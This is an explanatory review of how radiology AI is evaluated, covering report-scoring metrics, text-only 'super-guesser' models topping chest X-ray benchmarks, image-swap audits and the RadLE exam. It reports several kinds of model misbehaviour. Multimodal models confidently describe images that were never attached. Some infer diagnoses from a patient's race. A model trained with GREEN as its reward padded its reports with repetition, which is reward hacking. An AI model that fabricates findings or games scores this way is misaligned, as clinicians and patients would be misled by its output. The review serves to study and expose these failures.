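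Rewriting the reference reports can favour one model over another because models have their own styles. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the structures around it, in 59.6% of its drafts for one dataset, while MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the references were rewritten to combine the heart and its surroundings in one phrase, MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13. Style may therefore also explain why the VLCI model trained on Indiana reports did better on ReXrank's private test set.

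Most comparisons between models gave the same result when the reference reports were rewritten. For RadCliQ, a typical rewrite reversed the order of two models and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0% of 144 comparisons. A large lead is probably real, but a narrow one may reflect the house style of whoever wrote the references. Some scores are more sensitive to rewriting than others. Jeong and colleagues measured this sensitivity on a scale where 1 equals a score's normal variation between models and datasets, and found averages of 0.08 for CRIMSON, 0.25 for GREEN, 0.51 for RadCliQ and 0.74 for RadGraph F1.

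CheXbert F1 rarely produced a significant reversal either. However, the team used a common version that counts only five findings, and pneumothorax isn't one of them, so a model could miss every pneumothorax in the test set without lowering its score.

They recommend that a hospital test models against reference reports written in its own style, and that anyone making broader comparisons use several equivalent references and publish the spread of scores.

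### Improving one score at the expense of another

Developers also use scores to choose between drafts. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (October 2026), Zhao, Tang and colleagues examined how choosing by one score affects the others. They had 13 model configurations write 32 reports for each X-ray, then selected the report that agreed best with the other 31, varying only the measure of agreement.

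On MIMIC-CXR, the report selected as best from the same set of drafts depended on the score used. Selecting by RadGraph F1 instead of CheXbert F1 raised the RadGraph score by an average of 0.043 and lowered the 14-label CheXbert score by 0.022 to 0.028, depending on the averaging method. Selecting by word overlap improved word overlap and lowered the CheXbert score by slightly more.

The two F1 averages can move in opposite directions. Macro-F1 gives each of the 14 findings equal weight, however rare it is. Micro-F1 pools all the findings, so the common ones dominate. In another experiment, the team used rules to build a list of findings for each X-ray. On the Indiana data, where most patients are healthy, a rule designed for macro-F1 raised the average number of findings per X-ray from 1.1 to 9.8 when it could choose any combination. Between 3.1% and 8.8% of the added findings were correct,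 depending on the configuration. Average macro-F1 still rose by 0.044 while micro-F1 fell by 0.221, so a developer who published only macro-F1 could present the change as an improvement.

A score can also stay nearly the same when a report loses true findings. When a model turned one set of these lists into report text for MIMIC-CXR, 488 false findings and 215 true ones disappeared, and micro-F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.633. F1 gives missed and invented findings the same weight, though a doctor may consider one worse than the other.

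The risk is greater when a score is used in training. Corbière and colleagues describe an earlier project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. UniRG-CXR carries the same risk, so its lead needs to be confirmed with a metric that wasn't used to train it.

### Errors in the answer key

All these methods treat the radiologist's report as the truth. If the radiologist and the model both miss a pneumothorax, the two reports agree and the score doesn't change. If only the radiologist misses it, the model's report loses marks as if the model had invented the finding. Corbière and colleagues concede that some of the unsupported claims RadMatch counts may be findings the radiologist left out.

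Hedged wording is also hard to score. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) includes a MIMIC-CXR report in which pleural thickening "may be due to a small pleural effusion". Its program counts a hedged finding as present. Zhao and colleagues count a hedged finding in a draft as not reported, and they exclude findings that are uncertain in the reference report. Leaving them out avoids an arbitrary answer, but it also removes some of the cases that were hard for the radiologist.

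A second radiologist might have written a different reference report. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists check 200 reports, half of them generated, against the X-rays and count the errors. The reliability of one reader's count was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Both readers saw the same images, so much of the difference between their counts came from their own judgement.

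The reference may also contain information the model never had. In the printed example, the radiologist writes that an opacity at the base of the left lung has developed since an earlier X-ray. Jeong and colleagues gave their models only the current examination, as many tests do. GREEN counts omitting a change from a prior study as an error, so a draft can lose marks for making no comparison with an X-ray the model never saw, and may gain them for guessing "unchanged".

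Schwartz and colleagues propose RadRef, a score that needs no reference report. A model estimates from the X-ray how likely each finding is, and RadRef compares the draft with those estimates. It can catch a finding that both the draft and the radiologist left out, but only if the model's estimates are good. RadRef agreed with radiologists on which of two reports was better in 73.1% of pairs when MedGemma-27B made the estimates, but in 43.3% when the smaller MedGemma-4B did. Guessing would give 50%. RadRef also ignores which side a finding is on, so draft A would again lose no points for naming the wrong lung.

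### How well do automatic judges agree with radiologists?

Developers of newer scores can argue that their scores now agree with radiologists almost as well as radiologists agree with each other. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

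The best-known test is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted errors in 200 reports for 50 X-rays. RadMatch reached a τ of 0.79 there, close to the 0.81 between radiologists and well above the 0.63 published for GREEN. The older scores are much worse. Schwartz and colleagues compared pairs of ReXVal reports for the same X-ray. BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, agreed with the radiologists in 45.1% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON.

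RadMatch also did well in a separate audit. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but only 75 of the 100 it had labelled "significant". Radiologists also agree less with each other about significant errors. On a set of CT reports, their agreement was 0.69 for errors of any kind and 0.40 for significant ones. RadMatch reached 0.45 on the significant errors.

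However, the ReXVal reports are real reports about other patients, not drafts a model wrote for the same X-ray. Results on other data are lower. On RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the drafts, RadMatch reached 0.52. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on chest X-rays and on a second dataset covering nine types of imaging. When both used the same language model, CRIMSON scored 0.26 on the chest X-rays and 0.22 on the second dataset, while GREEN scored 0.33 and 0.42, although CRIMSON does better than GREEN on ReXVal. Language-model judges can also penalise differences in style too heavily, according to *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026).

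Some of the agreement may come from report length. A report with more findings has more room for errors, so a score can track error counts without recognising any errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by counting the findings in both reports. On the 624 drafts in RadEvalExpert, the count reached a τ of 0.26, ahead of GREEN at 0.18, RadCliQ at 0.14 and RadGraph F1 at 0.01. RadMatch did much better, scoring 0.45 on a sample of 200 drafts. This is good independent evidence for RadMatch, since the team was testing a rival judge, which scored 0.32.

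A more basic problem is that the radiologists in these tests compared a draft with the reference report. A judge that agrees with them can compare two texts as a radiologist would, but any mistake in the reference carries over into its scores. The two readers in the RadRef study worked from the X-rays instead. When CRIMSON ranked 100 generated reports by quality, it matched the readers' order for invented findings in about 76% of pairs. For missed findings, it matched one reader in 63.1% of pairs and the other in 49.2%, the latter no better than guessing. The readers agreed with each other on missed findings in only about 64% of pairs, so no score could have matched both closely. Bologna and colleagues also found that language-model judges miscount omissions.

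That weakness matters for safety because a radiologist can check an invented finding in the draft, but the text gives no sign of a missing one. Some scores can even be higher for an empty report than for a generated one. Schwartz and colleagues compared drafts from the model MAIRA-2 with an empty report on 150 MIMIC-CXR studies. The CRIMSON score was higher for the empty report in 54.7% of cases, with ties counted as half.

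### What a perfect score would leave unproven

If a model's drafts agreed with every reference report in every clinical detail, and the judge made no mistakes, this would establish claim 1 for those patients. But the drafts would also contain any mistakes in the reference reports.

The score would not measure how a radiologist works with the drafts or how the drafts affect patients. Corbière and colleagues say the next step is a reader study to measure how much reading and editing time a draft saves. Zhao and colleagues state that higher scores do not establish clinical safety.

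A high score also does not show that the model used the image. Corbière and colleagues wrote a fixed report describing a normal chest and used it for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per report by RadMatch's count, compared with 2.08 for the best of ten models, and only three models were significantly better than it. On the Indiana X-rays, which are mostly normal, the fixed report had 0.38 significant errors per report and the best model had 0.37.

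## A text-only model that topped a chest X-ray benchmark

If a fixed report can score nearly as well as the best model, a good score is weak evidence for claim 2, that the model uses the image. The simplest check is a text-only control. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University ran this check on several leading commercial models, which kept most of their accuracy without the images. They also trained a small text-only model, which came first on a large chest X-ray benchmark.

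### Answers about missing images

The team wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to the models with no image attached. Given a request to interpret "this chest X-ray", GPT-5 wrote a report with Findings and Impression sections that ruled out an effusion and a pneumothorax. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

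Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes an image that doesn't exist, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found mirages in more than 60% of answers on average. For most models, the rate rose to 90 to 100% when the team added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence. In 200 repeats for each of five types of medical image, with no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it answered "normal" or declined to answer. Some of these diseases were emergencies, such as a heart attack.

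Newer models have since replaced all of these. The closest thing to a rerun is *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also no longer the latest. The prompt said that one image was attached, though none was, and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. In 100 attempts each, Claude always declined, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in 11 and Gemini in about 6. But when the prompt added that the patient was a 32-year-old Black man, Claude answered sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 43 attempts and GPT-5.4 did so in 77. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the models were presenting a guess from population statistics as the reading of an X-ray.

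Vohra warns against comparing these rates with earlier ones, because the models had to fill in a form with a field for the diagnosis. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, Claude entered melanoma in that field in 94 of 100 attempts, though in 62 of those it also wrote in its reasoning that there was no image. Hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would pass on the melanoma entry without that caveat.

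### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the loss, the quantity that standard training makes as small as possible. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

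I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no" for 98% of patients, and the image always shows which answer is correct. Ignoring the image then raises the average loss by only 0.098. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, ignoring it would raise the loss by 0.693, about seven times as much. Most findings on a chest X-ray are rare, so learning to detect them often reduces a model's training loss only slightly.

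Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues added such cases when training ten models. They paired each question with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and made declining the correct response to all three. Before this training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of such inputs. Afterwards, they did so for between 2.9% and 18.1%.

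As a side effect, models sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid, in 3.5% to 25.0% of cases across four training runs of one model. Most of the remaining mirages involved the wrong image of the right kind, which in a hospital could be another patient's chest X-ray. The draft report would show no sign of the error.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues next removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They define the mirage score as

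accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images. Its accuracy was 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 71%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models' mirage scores were 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

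The mirage score doesn't subtract lucky guesses, which makes some benchmarks look worse than they are. The test questions from VQA-RAD, a small radiology benchmark, were all yes-or-no, so random guessing would get half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images and 50% without them, its mirage score would be 71%, even though the text hadn't helped it.

Some of the published counts also don't fit the headline result. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. But elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 758 of 2,000 questions without images on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. Its accuracy is 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points and a mirage score of 49%. The counts may come from a separate run, but either way, the average of 70 to 80% is a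 rough figure.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model to guess. To test this practice, the team gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, using two prompts. The mirage prompt was the ordinary question and didn't mention that the image was missing. The guessing prompt added that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess.

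GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the guessing prompt than with the mirage prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher with the mirage prompt in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. The questions were the same under both prompts, so a text-only control that involves telling the model the image is missing can underestimate how much it can answer from the text.

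Asadi and colleagues suspect that the two prompts trigger different ways of reasoning, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked inside models and found signs of two mechanisms. In one, the model follows biases in the text, and in the other it behaves as though it had an internal picture of the missing image.

### The winning model and its benchmark

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray examinations. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports, without the images. The developers kept 41,007 questions private for testing. MedGemma scored 83.24% on those, the highest of the eight models they tried.

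Pal and colleagues also had three radiology residents answer questions on 200 cases. The residents scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, and MedGemma scored 83.84%. Pal and colleagues presented this as AI surpassing expert radiologists, but residents are still in training.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions and answers, with the images removed. On the held-out test, this "super-guesser" outscored all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also beat the readers' average by more than 10%. Some of its explanations described features of X-rays it had never received, yet were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

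Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the test questions beforehand. It must have learned from the training questions how to predict the answers to new ones. ReXVQA's quality checks weren't designed to catch this. Reviewers compared 200 questions with their X-rays and found one mismatch. This shows that the answers generally fit the images, but not that the images are needed to answer the questions.

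### Where the clues come from

The wording of the answer options is one source of clues. In multiple-choice questions, the correct option is often longer or more specific than the others, and wrong options often contain words such as "always" or "never". In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on six medical benchmarks. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

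They then edited the options to remove one type of clue at a time, keeping the image, medical content and correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when the correct option no longer stood out by its length. It fell by 3.50 points when the edits removed absolute wording from wrong options, and by 4.77 points when they removed clues from phrases about location or direction. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the unedited wrong options less often, which is good evidence that length itself had influenced some of their choices.

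A text-only model can also score well by choosing common answers. In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) found that text alone was enough to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in their first collection on brain MRI scans. After they balanced the answers so that no option was usually right, this fell to 44.6%, close to the 39.5% expected from random guessing. On the final public test, the best model scored 47.5%, below the 49.4% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

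Two clinicians did no better, averaging 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the correct answers come from software measurements or clinical records, and a doctor can't reliably work them out by looking at the scan. Removing textual clues from a benchmark therefore doesn't ensure that it tests what a radiologist can see.

Older radiology benchmarks have the same weakness. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) removed the images from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two small sets of radiology questions, and several models still got 11.5% to 33% of the answers right. On open-ended questions from the team's own benchmark of CT and MRI images, the models got only 2% to 10% right without the images. The team drew the wrong options for its multiple-choice questions about disease from diseases of the same body region, and always included "no pathology seen". Text-only accuracy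 on the multiple-choice questions was about 25%, the same as chance.

Writing questions automatically can also introduce patterns. About 37% of ReXVQA's questions ask which finding is absent. GPT-4o wrote them from radiology reports, in which radiologists tend to rule out the same few conditions. A model trained on enough examples could learn which absences are usually the correct option. This could plausibly explain part of the super-guesser's success, though Asadi and colleagues didn't isolate the patterns it used. In an early review, Pal and colleagues also found that 10.8% of 120 sampled questions had several valid answers, most often those about absent findings. They revised the process afterwards.

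Finally, a model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. VQA-RAD is especially at risk because its images and cases come from a free online database. Asadi and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro answered without images, naming the benchmark in the prompt made it more accurate on both benchmarks they tried. They take this as a sign that it had learned the benchmarks' patterns, and perhaps some of their test questions, from public data. Keeping a test set private helps prevent its questions from leaking, but a model can still use patterns that the set shares with public ones. ReXVQA's private questions came from the same process as its training questions, so they may share such patterns.

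### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose removing the questions that models can answer without images. In their procedure, B-Clean, every model being compared first takes the benchmark without images, using the mirage prompt. The researchers delete each question that at least one model got right, then test all the models on the rest with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it answers correctly.

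They ran the procedure without the optional step on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

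Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, but the other two models changed places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro.

B-Clean removes many good questions along with the bad ones. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove nearly half of such a benchmark even if its text contained no clues. The actual losses were 77% for MicroVQA and 74% for MedXpertQA-MM, so guessing could account for much of the reduction.

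The remaining questions are also an unusual selection, because every model got them wrong without the image. Some probably have wording that points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Wang and colleagues repair questions instead, which saves more of them but takes more work and can miss clues nobody thought to look for.

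### Swapping the X-ray

The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions from the benchmark it was then tested on, which limits what its win shows about other models. The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be worked out from the text of the questions, but another model with the same score may have got there by reading the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues likewise write that they "do not claim that models never use images". A high mirage score doesn't prove that a model ignores X-rays either, since it may fall back on the text only when the image is missing.

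To find out whether a model uses the image, researchers have to change the image while keeping the question the same. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems whose weights are public: five large multimodal models, two text-only controls, and an image-only classifier built on the image encoder RAD-DINO. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, most of which asked whether a particular finding was present.

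For each question about a finding, the team replaced the X-ray with two from other patients. One had the same label for that finding and the other had the opposite label. They then took the questions that a system had originally answered correctly and calculated three rates:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.
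- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, originally gave 1,150 correct answers about findings. With opposite-label X-rays, it changed 48.4% of these answers, as it should have. With same-label X-rays, it kept 74.3% and wrongly changed the other 25.7%. Its SSP is 48.4 − 25.7, or 22.7. A perfect system would score 100. A system that ignores the image scores 0, and one that changes its answers at random should score about 0.

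| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the image |
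| Two text-only controls | 100 | 0 | 0 | Receive no image |

(Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the formula because it didn't answer every question after both swaps.)

Three of the five multimodal models therefore use the X-ray, though about half of their correct answers stay the same when the finding changes to its opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so they didn't depend on the finding. The models fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, so the result is unlikely to depend on one hospital's images.

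The audit also shows why removing the image is a weaker test than swapping it. Nearly half of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers changed when an X-ray with the opposite finding replaced the original, but the model still gave 64.3% of its originally correct answers without any image. Removing the image can understate how much a model uses it, because accuracy without an image partly reflects the model's default answer and how often that answer is right.

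### What accuracy hid

The text-only control MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% across all 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on a subset where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes".

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared the systems on 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the X-ray. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a system that always says "yes" scores 50%. The best multimodal model, Gemma-4-26B, scored 63.4% and the control scored 53.0%. On the questions that both answered, Gemma led by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 7.9 to 12.9). The image clearly helped, but the advantage is small for a model meant to read X-rays.

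Two board-certified radiologists did much better than the systems on 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the X-rays at a higher resolution, which may explain some of the gap. SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity on the replacement X-rays, minus 100, so radiologists who did equally well on those X-rays would have SSPs of roughly 72 and 64. The highest SSP among the multimodal models was 30.9.

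On a separate set of 80 cases, all with the finding present, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A claim that a model beat radiologists means little unless the test also includes patients without the finding.

The swaps can't show which part of an X-ray a model relied on, so a model that detects chest tubes instead of pneumothoraxes could still have a positive SSP. To check for this, the team blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. For the three multimodal models that use the image, this changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers, more than covering an equally large area elsewhere did.

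Low figures here don't prove that a model relied on the wrong part of the image. Two radiologists who read masked X-rays changed 13.3% and 38.4% of their correct answers, because there was often enough evidence outside the masked box. The masks are also harder to apply to other datasets because they need a radiologist's markings, whereas the swaps need only a label for each X-ray.

The audit included no closed commercial models and no report writing, so it doesn't show how much a given hospital's drafting software uses the image. But the swap test needs only a system's output, and Lotfinia and colleagues point out that it could also be used on generated reports. A hospital could generate a draft from an X-ray showing a pneumothorax, then replace the image with one from a patient without a pneumothorax and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the new draft still reports a pneumothorax,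 that finding didn't come from the new X-ray.

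## Radiology's Last Exam: a private test of hard cases

The CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to compare leading general-purpose models with radiologists on difficult cases. Its cases are private. The question is the same for every patient, so a model cannot work out the answer from the question. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 50 cases.

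### How the first version worked

Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. They took only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets.

Every model received the same instructions to give the single most specific diagnosis, without explanations or any statement of uncertainty. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

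Since the prompt gave no information about the individual patient, a text-only model like the one that topped ReXVQA would have scored close to zero. A correct diagnosis on RadLE is therefore good evidence for claim 2, that the model used the image, though it doesn't show which part of the image the model relied on.

The lab withholds the images and answers, and its own radiologists score new models. This reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because testing a commercial model means uploading the images to the company that runs it. Datta and colleagues switched off data sharing but could not rule out that some logs remained. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the answer key the way Rafferty and Rajan checked the MIMIC-CXR labels.

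### From 30% to 57% in 100 days

The lab tested five models in August 2025. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which the lab published on 20 November, reports results for a sixth model on the same cases, with the same prompt and scoring.

| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 83% |
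| Four radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run on Google's website | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs through the developer interface | 57% |

GPT-5's mistakes often began with misreading the image. In one case it missed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder, and reported cysts in two normal kidneys, so it diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high through the developer interface increased GPT-5's score only from 25% to 26%, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

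A later study of chest imaging points to the same weakness. Accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images to the model in words, according to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an AuntMinnie news report on a paper in the journal *Radiology*.

Gemini 3.0 Pro's improvement on GPT-5 is large and held up in all three repeat runs, which scored 26, 29.5 and 30 out of 50. Its lead over the trainees is less certain. The RadLE paper gives trainee scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average about 56%, not the 45% given as their overall score. The models' scores by image type do match their totals. If 56% is correct, Gemini scored below the trainees on the website and about level with them through the developer interface. Either way, it scored well below the radiologists.

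### One wrong answer, one "I don't know"

The first version forced models to guess, because it gave them no way to express doubt and did not penalize wrong answers. RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases. It lets readers answer "I don't know" and asks them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists when the lab had not yet published a full paper.

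The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If an image shows an abnormal connection between blood vessels in the lung and a model answers "pneumonia" with full confidence, it loses 10 points. That cancels out one fully confident correct answer. Answering "I don't know" would have scored 0.

If p is the chance that an answer is right, giving it with full confidence earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

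points. This is positive only when p is above 50%. A model that was right in 30% of cases and always fully confident would finish on −800, far below a model that declined every case.

The rule can also rank a less accurate model higher. Over 100 cases, a model with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, all fully confident, scores 400 points. A model with 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions scores 500.

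The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy. Most of their advantage over Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to come from knowing when they might be wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model refers uncertain cases to a specialist.

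Models with public weights and models trained for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, frequently with medium or high confidence. Many of the report-writing models that researchers test on MIMIC-CXR belong to these groups.

RadLE's scoring penalizes a confident error as much as it rewards a confident correct answer. A hospital may reasonably weigh the two differently. If a wrong answer does harm L and a right one brings benefit G, answering is worthwhile only when p, the probability of being right, is above L / (L + G). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and a model that abstains at the right times for RadLE would answer far too often.

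### Calibration in a draft report

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the findings it reports with 80% confidence are present. To be useful, its confidence must also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that was right 70% of the time and reported 70% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist could not tell which answers to check.

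Ordinary drafts don't show the radiologist how confident the model was in each statement. "Small right pneumothorax" reads the same whether the model was almost certain or close to choosing "no pneumothorax". If a draft has ten statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole draft is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% or so of such drafts contain at least one wrong statement, which the radiologist can't identify from the wording alone.

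The software can't simply print the probability the model computed for each word, because that number depends on phrasing as well as on the patient. If a model divides its probability between "pneumothorax" and "air in the pleural space", each phrase looks doubtful even when the finding is clear.

Radiologists express doubt with phrases such as "may represent". *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes an expert-checked ranking of common hedging phrases that assigns a probability to each finding. This makes the doubt in a human report measurable. But a model trained on such reports may learn to use "may represent" where radiologists usually do, regardless of its own error rate. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, argue that using generated reports safely requires both accurate predictions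 and indicators that clinicians can interpret.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores for each sentence would not warn readers about a finding that the draft omits. To cover omissions, software would need to report its confidence about each finding on a fixed list of dangerous ones, including those it marks as absent.

Models also may not decline to answer even when given the option. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) let models choose "none of the above" when the breast image was blank, missing or replaced with an unrelated photo. Only InternVL and Qwen chose it much more often in these conditions. MedGemma never chose it when asked to grade the suspicion of cancer from an unrelated photo. When there was no image, InternVL sometimes chose it with a confidence near zero, so even a correct refusal could come with a meaningless confidence score.

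### A second benchmark, with routine cases

RadLE's cases are unusual by design. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) compared ten models on 360 cases from Eurorad, a public teaching collection with many rare diseases, and 360 from routine work at a Chinese hospital. Each model read the clinical history and listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

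Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3. For one patient, "angioedema" (a type of swelling) earned 1 point, "hereditary angioedema" earned 2, and the full diagnosis with its location and cause earned 3. The first diagnosis on the list kept its full grade, the second kept 80%, and so on down to 20%. The highest of these weighted grades became the score for the case. No model's average score reached 1.5 on either set.

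OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones. The other commercial models also scored lower on the routine cases, possibly because they had seen Eurorad pages in training. The routine cases weren't harder for every model, since InternVL3-78B, a Chinese model, scored 0.48 on the teaching cases and 0.75 on the routine ones. The Chinese language doesn't explain the commercial models' lower scores either, because all ten models did worse when Wu and colleagues translated the histories into English. Differences in the diseases or in how the two sources write a history could still explain part of the gap.

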